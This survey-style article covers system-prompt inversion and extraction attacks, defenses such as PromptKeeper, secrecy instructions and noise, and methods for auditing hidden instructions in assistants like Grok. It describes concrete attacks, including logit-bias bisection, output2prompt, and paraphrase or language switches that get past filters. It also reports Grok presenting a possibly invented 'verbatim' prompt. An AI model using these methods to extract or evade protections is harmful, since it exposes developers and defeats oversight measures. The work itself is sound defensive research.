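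Logit2text did best at a temperature of 1 and worse at higher and lower settings. With top-K and top-p sampling, it did well only when the settings kept almost all of the distribution. Morris and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the settings that protected the prompt also changed what the model writes. High temperatures make answers less coherent and low ones make them less varied, so these defenses also make the output worse for honest users.

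### Changes that an outsider can undo

Temperature is weak protection against anyone who can read probabilities. It divides every logit by the same number, so it divides every log-ratio by that number. In the "Once upon a" example, the logits of " time" and " midnight" differ by 3. At a temperature of 2, their probabilities are 0.74 and 0.16, and the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.5. An outsider who knows the temperature can double this to get 3 again, and one who doesn't has only a single number to guess. Information is lost only at extreme temperatures, where rounding hides the differences between tokens, and at exactly 0, where only the top token remains.

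A provider that cuts off some tokens can still reveal their probabilities, because a suitable set of D + 1 exact values determines all the others. The four-token model from the theory section has D = 2, so three tokens can be enough. Suppose the provider deletes token 4 and rescales the other probabilities to 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. Rescaling leaves their ratios unchanged. The log-ratio of token 1 to token 3 is −h₂ = −1, so h₂ = 1. The log-ratio of token 2 to token 3 is −h₁ = −2, so h₁ = 2. Anyone who knows *W* can then calculate the deleted token's logit, h₁ − h₂ = 1. If the provider had also deleted token 2, the remaining ratio would give only h₂, and h₁ could be anything.

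For Llama 2 7B, the equivalent of those three tokens is 4,097 of 32,000, about 13% of the vocabulary. Logit2text needed nearly the whole distribution, whichever entries Morris and colleagues deleted, but they replaced the deleted entries with the mean, which is a poor guess. An outsider with the model's weights could instead calculate the missing entries and give the inverter a complete distribution. Logit2text's poor results with missing entries therefore don't show that an interface could safely return 5,000 exact logprobs.

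### Why a limit of 20 still helps

An outsider who sees the top 20 logprobs can compute at most 19 log-ratios, too few to determine the 4,096 unknown entries in Llama 2's hidden vector. Reading more of the answer doesn't close the gap because each step has its own hidden vector, so 64 steps would give 1,216 equations for 262,144 unknowns. The outsider also learns that every other token ranks below the twentieth, which rules out some hidden vectors but leaves a region of possible ones.

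This protection works only if the outsider cannot choose which tokens appear. If an interface applied a logit bias before listing its top 20, each query could reveal 19 new tokens, and about 216 queries would recover 4,096 log-ratios. OpenAI blocked this method in 2024, but bisection still works on any service that accepts a logit bias with greedy decoding.

Nazir and colleagues say that removing logit bias would stop PILS but make the interface less useful. For example, developers would lose an easy way to ban a word. Some providers have deprecated the setting but not removed it. Nazir and colleagues also advise against relying only on the cost of queries, or on the model's later training, to protect a sensitive prompt.

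A provider could instead add noise to the probabilities it reports. If the noise differs for every query, a caller can average it away, since 100 repetitions reduce the typical error tenfold. Noise that stays the same for a given prompt would prevent this averaging, but honest callers would also get consistently wrong probabilities.

### Text only, at temperature 0

Morris and colleagues concluded that the "only foolproof way" to protect a prompt is to return only text and set the temperature to 0, which makes decoding greedy. Their reason was that an outsider could otherwise rebuild the probabilities by sampling many answers and counting tokens. But their own bisection method works at temperature 0, so the rule would also have to exclude logit bias. Earlier in the paper, they suggested sampling as a defense because greedy answers make bisection easy. The two suggestions suit different interfaces,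 since sampling hinders callers who can set a logit bias and greedy decoding hinders those who can't.

Even with logit bias excluded, later results contradict the word "foolproof", although the recovery rates are low. Inv2A recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly from single texts, and GPT-4o recovered 4.3% in the same tests after seeing only four examples. Those texts were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, so the results don't test greedy decoding directly. Skapars and colleagues did use greedy text, and their search recovered about a sixth of very short random prompts.

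The rule offers even less protection for system prompts, because the outsider can ask different questions. Output2prompt sends four requests, each for a list of 16 items, so it would probably still get most of the variety it needs under greedy decoding. Providers haven't adopted the rule, and several leading models in 2026 don't accept a temperature of 0.

### Inv2A's tests of sampling and noise

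*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* includes tests of two kinds of defense. The first changes the temperature at which the target writes the single answer that the inverter reads:

| Temperature | Inv2A, BLEU | Inv2A, exact match | Output2prompt, BLEU | Output2prompt, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 6.90% | 29.6 | 5.80% |
| 1.0 | 34.8 | 6.95% | 29.1 | 5.90% |
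| 2.0 | 30.1 | 4.55% | 24.5 | 3.95% |

Changing the temperature between 0.5 and 1 made almost no difference. At 2, both inverters lost about five BLEU points and a third of their exact matches. The researchers call the loss under such extreme conditions very severe, though both inverters kept most of their performance. The test may understate the effect of a temperature of 2 because the researchers also sampled with a top-K of 50 and a top-p of 0.9. Those limits remove many of the unlikely words that a high temperature would otherwise let through.

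The researchers report that changing top-K and top-p had little effect on Inv2A either. The opposite happened with logit2text. The difference makes sense because a text inverter does not rely on the unlikely tokens that these settings remove.

The other defense adds random noise inside the model. The researchers considered training the model with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model memorises less, but ruled it out as too expensive for models already in use. Instead they added Gaussian noise to the first layer, because their measurements suggested that the early layers matter most for inversion. This worked better than changing the temperature, but it also damaged the model's ordinary answers. The best compromise they found was noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 in the layer's feed-forward part, which still reduced the BLEU of those answers by about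 8%. (The paper writes BLEU points as percentages elsewhere, so this may mean eight points.)

BLEU measures how much the wording changed, so it is hard to tell how much worse the answers were for a user. An attacker could also train an inverter on the noisy model's answers, which might restore some of the lost accuracy. Changing a model's weights doesn't always hinder an inverter. The researchers tested Inv2A, without retraining it, on a version of Llama 2 7B Chat whose weights had been rounded to four bits to save memory. It scored a BLEU of 36.1, about the same as on the original model.

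The paper concludes that existing defenses offer limited protection. That is a fair reading of its tests, but they cover only sampling and noise, and developers of deployed assistants more often rely on instructions and filters.

### Instructions and filters

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, compared several defenses on 79 real system prompts from the GPT Store. They attacked each one with 16 adversarial extraction queries and with output2prompt. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. The simpler defenses work as follows:

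- The query filter has GPT-3.5 look for suspicious queries and rewrite them.
- The secrecy instruction is a sentence at the end of the system prompt that tells the model not to reveal it.
- The similarity filter compares embeddings of the answer and the system prompt. If they are too close, it generates a new answer without the system prompt.

The table gives the attacker's token F1, so lower scores mean better protection:

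| Defense | Llama, extraction | Llama, output2prompt | Mistral, extraction | Mistral, output2prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 | 59.2 | 37.2 |
| Query filter | 48.8 | 31.9 | 52.4 | 33.5 |
| Secrecy instruction | 55.6 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 34.3 |
| Similarity filter | 25.7 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 21.5 |

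The last row, where there was no prompt to recover, is a useful baseline for any test of system prompts. Output2prompt still had an F1 of about 22, just by writing text that resembles a system prompt, and its cosine similarity was 83 on both models. Its F1 on an undefended Llama was 33.6, less than 12 points above this baseline, so it recovered much less about the real prompts than that score suggests.

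The query filter did little because its rewrites often kept the attack intact. For example, it rewrote a demand to ignore the previous instructions and spell-check them as a polite request to check their spelling. The similarity filter worked much better against extraction, but its embedding model was trained mainly on English. If an attacker asked for the system prompt in French, the filter would measure little similarity to the original. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had already found a similar weakness in a filter that blocks any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, since a paraphrase gets past it. None of these three defenses lowered output2prompt's score by more than four points.

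The evidence on secrecy instructions is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction worked in 18% of cases against extraction and in none against output2prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that a stronger version, which also described the known types of attack, reduced extraction by 18.4%. But *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instructions prevent extraction. Its tests used only attacks written by hand, while Zheng and colleagues used an agent that adapts its questions. This difference may partly explain the conflicting results. Whether an instruction works probably also depends on how well the target model follows instructions.

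Zheng and colleagues call their 18.4% the practical upper bound for defenses that consist of added text, but their experiment doesn't establish this, since someone may find better text. *PSM* (2025) describes a search for such text in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short suffix to the system prompt to reduce leakage while keeping the assistant useful. The method needs no access to the target's weights, so a developer could use it with a closed model. However, it is designed to stop extraction, and a better refusal doesn't hide the prompt's effect on ordinary answers.

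### Replacing answers that reveal too much

PromptKeeper was the only defense in the table that clearly hindered output2prompt. It tests whether an answer looks as if it came from the system prompt, without comparing their wording:

1. Generate an answer *r* to the query *q* under the real system prompt *p*, and calculate its average log-likelihood, *M* = (1/*n*) Σ log P(*r*_i | *p*, *q*, *r*_{<i}), where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer.
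2. Compare *M* with two distributions estimated in advance, one from answers written with the system prompt and one from answers written without it. Their densities at *M* give the ratio Λ = g_with(*M*) / g_without(*M*).
3. If Λ is below a threshold, return the answer. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of answers that depend on the prompt would pass.
4. Otherwise, answer the query again under a dummy prompt, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions.

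The service could refuse to answer instead of using a dummy prompt, but a refusal also reveals information about the hidden prompt. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an assistant that drafts emails of at most 100 words. An attacker told it to say "I draft at most 20 words" and then repeated the request with other numbers up to 200. The service refused only when the number was close to 100, which revealed the limit. With the dummy prompt, it repeated the sentence for every number.

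PromptKeeper reduced the extraction attack's score almost to the level with no system prompt. It was less effective against output2prompt, removing about 78% of the inverter's advantage over that baseline on Llama and 60% on Mistral. Jiang and colleagues describe the attacker's performance as very close to the baseline, which fits the extraction result better than the output2prompt result.

PromptKeeper could make the assistant much less useful to honest users. The "with" distribution is estimated from ordinary conversations, so it includes answers in which the assistant is simply doing its job. Taken literally, a 5% threshold would replace most of those answers too. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report that PromptKeeper balanced secrecy well with following the system prompt, as rated by GPT-4, and that a looser threshold improved the ratings. The fraction of honest users' answers that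 it replaces would measure the effect on them more directly. Some loss seems unavoidable, since a customer who asks what the assistant can do wants the same information that output2prompt collects.

PromptKeeper also needs the log-likelihood of each answer. A company that runs its own model has this, but an app developer using a closed model may not. If the system prompt changes with each query, for example because the app inserts retrieved documents, the service has to estimate the two distributions again. Jiang and colleagues suggest storing the distributions for common templates or approximating them with a smaller model, but leave testing to later work.

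### Substitute prompts

Another approach is to let the attacker extract a prompt that is useless to read. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the system prompt with a substitute that makes the model behave the same way but contains no readable instructions. The researchers tried 105 extraction queries from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, which often revealed an ordinary system prompt in full. In the paper's example with the substitute, the same query produced only a short piece of role-play that left out the critical instructions.

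ProxyPrompt, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, replaces the prompt's text with vectors. It takes the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model and trains them on typical queries until they have the desired effect. This requires the model's weights and a way to insert vectors in place of text. Developers who use a model through a commercial API have neither, so the provider would have to offer the defense.

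A substitute prompt is supposed to leave the assistant's answers unchanged, and output2prompt reads only those answers. A perfect substitute would therefore offer no protection, because output2prompt could recover the original instructions equally well from the same answers. A less faithful substitute might confuse output2prompt, but only by changing the answers that customers receive.

### Can a prompt be kept secret?

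Zhang and colleagues argue that inversion makes detection and filtering ineffective, because output2prompt uses only normal questions. They conjecture that prompts are inherently vulnerable and say that developers shouldn't treat them as secrets. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito reached the same conclusion in 2023 from their work on prompt extraction.

The argument is strongest for query filters, because a service can't block a question such as "How can you help me?" without turning away real customers. The argument is weaker for defenses that examine answers, as PromptKeeper's results show, though an inverter trained on the answers that pass PromptKeeper might do better.

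An attack on a "vulnerable" prompt may reveal its exact wording or only its general purpose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their inverter, output2prompt, may fail to recover exact text, including worked examples that a developer has put in the prompt for the model to imitate. Inverters of this kind therefore pose little threat to a developer whose advantage lies in carefully chosen examples or precise wording. Keeping such a prompt confidential can still be worthwhile, even if a rival can work out what the app does.

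The reply doesn't make it safe to put a password in a prompt, because extraction can recover text that inversion would miss, and no defense tested here is guaranteed to prevent extraction. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the only way to keep a prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. A developer can do this with a password by storing it in ordinary software outside the model, but not with an instruction such as "recommend our own products first", which is useful only if it influences the model's answers.

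## Auditing concealed instructions in deployed assistants

Customers who notice that an assistant keeps recommending its maker's products may suspect a hidden instruction. They would still have to work out what the instruction is and show that the behaviour comes from a prompt rather than the model's training. Several public disputes about chatbots since 2025 have depended on one or both of these points.

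### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had caused this and blamed a former OpenAI employee. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Two days later, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. A statement quoted by IT-Online said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI restored the old prompt, announced stricter reviews and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub.

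xAI gave few details of the change, but Grok had already offered its own version. As Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reports, the chatbot gave the columnist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the "verbatim" prompt. The text told Grok to accept the narrative as real and to reflect it "even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Tufekci warned, in a column quoted by Simanaitis (2025), that Grok might have made it up. It could have pieced together a plausible prompt from public comment, since it was also citing posts and media reports as evidence of tampering. xAI's statement confirms that the prompt changed, but not that Tufekci's text is accurate.

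In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI traced this to an update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Its engineers had the prompt, but they still had to run ablations, removing parts and comparing the results, to find the lines responsible. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists three such lines. One described Grok as not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another was only an instruction to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. An auditor could easily have overlooked that line even in a perfectly recovered prompt.

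In a case from October 2026, an analyst at the company Redact found 102 blocks of hidden instructions in the code of about 80 WhatsApp help pages. According to РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода*, which cites Wired, the instructions prohibited a support bot from recommending that users contact any data protection authority, and from citing privacy laws even if the user raised them. A WhatsApp spokesman said that a bug had exposed text written only for an internal chatbot, and that support bots should explain WhatsApp's features and not give legal advice. Users would have seen only answers that didn't mention a regulator, and a model without these instructions might have written the same answers.

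Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, reviewed the prompts of 88 commercial AI products and judged that 34 contained at least one instruction that worked against users. Three experts had to agree on that label. One prompt forbade the assistant to say that it was an AI language model. Another told the assistant to include the user's personal information in its answers without disclosing that it had access to that information.

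The 88 prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, so products with easily extracted prompts may be over-represented. The collectors say they repeat each extraction in separate chats to rule out text invented by the model. Lin and colleagues compared the collections and found 50 of the 88 products in a second one, but the two texts overlapped by more than 70% in only 22 cases. Different versions of a prompt can explain a low overlap. For the other 38 products, the only evidence that the prompts are authentic is the collectors' account of their checks.

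No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an inverter on a live product. Their evidence came from the developer, leaks, web page code or asking the chatbot.

### What developers publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude models in August 2024, as ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The published updates do not apply to the company's API. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The copy of Claude Opus 4.6's prompt that Lin and colleagues used has 102,000 characters, while another copy with full tool descriptions has 237,000.

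xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025, but the instructions behind the July incident were ones that it thought it had retired. A list of the prompts a company intends to use would not necessarily include them.

Even developers who build on a model may not know all the text it receives. Willison (2025) described what appeared to be a hidden prompt that OpenAI adds to GPT-5 requests through its API, and asked for official documentation. In May 2026, the Washington Post covered a hobbyist from Iceland who had persuaded the leading chatbots to disclose their instructions. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026), these instructions ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words.

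Published prompts also go out of date. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on governing prompts, notes that frequent edits make it hard to tell which version was active at a given time. Someone investigating a complaint about an answer needs the version that was active when the assistant gave it.

### Access and confidentiality

The main argument for giving auditors access to system prompts is that a prompt can make a well-behaved model act against its users, so testing the underlying model isn't enough. *Position is Power* (2025) argues that system prompts can introduce bias and so belong in audits alongside training data and outputs. System prompts can also be evidence of a crime. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai court that sent two developers to prison after finding that they had rewritten system prompts to get around a companion app's ethical limits. They also cite a survey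 in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts.

Developers reply that rivals could copy the design work in a prompt and that attackers could study it for weaknesses. ITPro quotes Peter van der Putten, who directs an AI lab at the software company Pegasystems, as saying that publishing prompts matters more than any associated risk. One study of deployed apps found that most already leak parts of their prompts to anyone who asks in the right way, which weakens the security argument. Secrecy then mostly keeps the instructions from ordinary users, who don't try to extract them.

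Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers submit prompts to independent auditors, who keep them confidential and certify those that meet a standard. This would protect the design work, but the auditors would have to trust that the app runs the text they reviewed. Tests on outputs could help them check this even if the tests cannot recover a prompt, because the auditors already have a text to compare against the app's behavior.

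### Checking a recovered prompt

Because an inverter returns a prompt even when there is none to recover, a recovered instruction is only a hypothesis. An auditor could check it as follows:

1. Choose new questions, not used in the recovery, that the assistant would probably answer differently with and without the suspected instruction.
2. Run the same model several times on these questions with the recovered prompt, with the published prompt if there is one, and with no system prompt.
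3. Compare each set of answers with the assistant's, allowing for the normal variation between runs.
4. Delete the suspected instruction from the recovered prompt and repeat. If the match is just as good without it, the answers don't support that instruction.

The second step requires access to the model without the app's prompt, usually through the provider's API. If the API also adds hidden text, as GPT-5's apparently did, the comparison is less reliable.

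If the weights are open, the auditor can make a more precise comparison by calculating how likely the observed answers are under each prompt. Let *p* be the published prompt, *c* the candidate, and *y*_i the assistant's answer to question *u*_i, asked in a separate chat. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio Λ is

log Λ = Σ [log P(*y*_i | *c*, *u*_i) − log P(*y*_i | *p*, *u*_i)]

Suppose a shop's published prompt tells its assistant to help customers choose a kettle, and the candidate adds an order to recommend the shop's own brand first. All the numbers in this example are invented:

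| Question | Log-probability of the answer under *p* | Under *c* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kettle is the quietest? | −41.2 | −39.0 | +2.2 |
| Which kettle is the cheapest? | −35.6 | −34.9 | +0.7 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | −52.3 | −52.5 | −0.2 |
| Which kettle will last longest? | −47.0 | −45.1 | +1.9 |
| Total | −176.1 | −171.5 | +4.6 |

The exponential of 4.6 is about 100, so these answers are about 100 times as likely under the candidate as under the published prompt. The candidate could still be much less than 99% probable. If the auditor had initially considered the published prompt 50 times as probable as the candidate, the candidate would now be only twice as probable as the published prompt. Both could also be wrong, since the real prompt might tell the assistant to favour products with high profit margins, which could produce similar answers.

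The ratio Λ also limits false alarms. When the published prompt is in use, the average of Λ is at most 1, because the sum of P(*y* | *p*) × P(*y* | *c*)/P(*y* | *p*) over all possible answers cannot exceed 1. A ratio of 100 or more can therefore occur at most 1% of the time. This limit holds only if the auditor chose the candidate before collecting the answers. If the auditor tries 50 candidates and keeps the best, the limit rises to 50%. An auditor who gets many candidates from an inverter should pick one and test it on fresh answers.

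The calculation also assumes that the auditor has the right weights, sampling settings and chat format. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had a different output distribution from the weights Meta released. A service might, for example, have compressed its copy to save money. Questions that the disputed instruction shouldn't affect, such as the one about descaling, provide a partial check. If their answers are unusually improbable under both prompts, the auditor's copy of the model probably differs from the shop's.

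### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a test for developers who suspect that a rival has copied their prompt. It reads only text:

1. Run the original prompt on 25 questions, three times each. Turn the answers into embeddings and average them for each question.
2. Do the same with an unrelated prompt from the same field, as a baseline.
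3. Put the same questions to the suspected app. For each question, measure how similar its answers are to the original's, and subtract the baseline's similarity to the original.
4. Declare a match if the difference is positive for more than half of the questions.

They tried the test on four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, with eight sets of questions. They report the AUC, the probability that a copy scores higher than an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC averaged 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. It was 0.5 or lower in 11 of 128 combinations, though five of these involved a data-loading error. The test works poorly on short answers. On one set of questions with short, structured answers, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from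 0.978 to 0.547.

The choice of questions also matters. The prompt accounted for 43% of the variation in answers to maths problems but less than 2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test whose questions mostly have one standard answer. Selecting the questions that most separated the original and baseline prompts raised the cross-model AUC by 0.12.

A copied prompt produced a positive difference on 78.6% of questions, so Chen and colleagues calculate that a majority vote over 25 questions would detect more than 99.9% of copies. But they expect the difference to average about zero for an app with an unrelated prompt. If positive and negative differences are then equally common, a majority vote would wrongly flag an innocent developer half the time. Requiring at least 18 positive results out of 25 would reduce false alarms to about 2% and detection to about 85%, assuming the questions are independent.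 The 85% is an average across model pairs, including some for which the test barely works.

Unlike a developer looking for copies, an auditor may need to distinguish a published prompt from the same prompt with one concealed line added. The unrelated prompts in these experiments, by contrast, gave the model a different task. Chen and colleagues designed their test to recognise a prompt after rewording, and its AUC was at least 0.889 even for complete rewrites, so it would probably report a match despite the extra line. Asking questions aimed at the suspected line, and scoring the answers by likelihood where possible, would be a better test.

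*PromptCARE* (2023) proposed that a prompt's owner watermark it so that secret trigger words in a query produce a recognisable response. An auditor could watermark a certified prompt this way if the developer cooperated. But the auditor would infer a copy when there was no statistically significant difference between the suspected service's responses and those of the watermarked prompt, and a test with too few queries would also show no such difference, even if the service used another prompt.

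Other tests look for changes in a service without needing its prompt. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of texts collected at different times and can detect subtle prompt injections. The test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin had a median power of 77.4% with an average of ten samples per prompt, so it typically detected a given alteration about three times in four. These tests can't identify the cause of a change, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists compression, fine-tuning, prompt injection and a substituted model as possible explanations. Regular testing could still have shown that Grok changed on 14 May, and an auditor could then have asked xAI for the prompt's edit history around that date.

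### Triggers and names

One block of WhatsApp's hidden instructions applied only if the user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. Like the historian prompt that changes on a keyword, it would leave little trace in ordinary conversations. But an auditor can guess that a support bot has special rules about legal threats and send pairs of questions that differ only in whether they mention a lawyer. Matching answers rule out only the triggers the auditor tried.

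An inverter can also recover the gist of an instruction but lose the name that makes it important. According to in.gr, one of Grok's instructions is not to rely on the views of Elon Musk or xAI when a user asks for its opinion on a controversial political topic. A recovered version might mention only "public figures." If the model's weights are open, an auditor could insert different names into the recovered instruction and compare the likelihoods; otherwise, they could ask the model the same questions about Musk and several other executives.

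### Prompted or trained

Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained milder after xAI removed the February 2025 instructions about them. The Decoder reports that the answers were still milder in April tests, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. It suggests fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities as the cause. Changes in the posts and articles that Grok drew on could also be the cause. An inverter can only output a prompt, so given the milder answers, it might have output an instruction that no longer existed.

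Running the model without a system prompt is the most direct way to tell whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or from the model itself. If the behaviour persists, the prompt isn't needed to explain it. Auditors can't run this test when a model is available only inside an app.

The same answer can come from the prompt in one version of a model and from training in the next. Willison notes that Claude 4.6's prompt stated that Trump was president, because the model might otherwise have denied it. Anthropic dropped the line for version 4.7, whose training data extended to January 2026, so a user who asked both versions who was president would have noticed no difference.

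A model's knowledge of events after its training ended is easier to trace to its prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a Claude prompt stating that Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 and that Claude knows of this "only from this notice". If Claude describes the suspension correctly when web search is off and the user hasn't mentioned it, the information almost certainly comes from the prompt.

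A prompt can also suppress a habit that the model learned in training. The instructions for OpenAI's programming tool Codex forbid it to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and several other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added the rule after users noticed that ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins too often. If the rule works, Codex's answers look like those of a model that never had the habit, so they give an inverter almost no evidence of the rule.

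Asking a model about itself many times helps to rule out invented answers. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditor has to identify a model's hidden behaviour from its answers. According to the auditor's instructions, a model with a hidden behaviour tends to name the same one repeatedly, while other models tend to invent a different goal each time. But the hidden behaviour in that experiment came from fine-tuning, so consistent answers don't show that a prompt is responsible.
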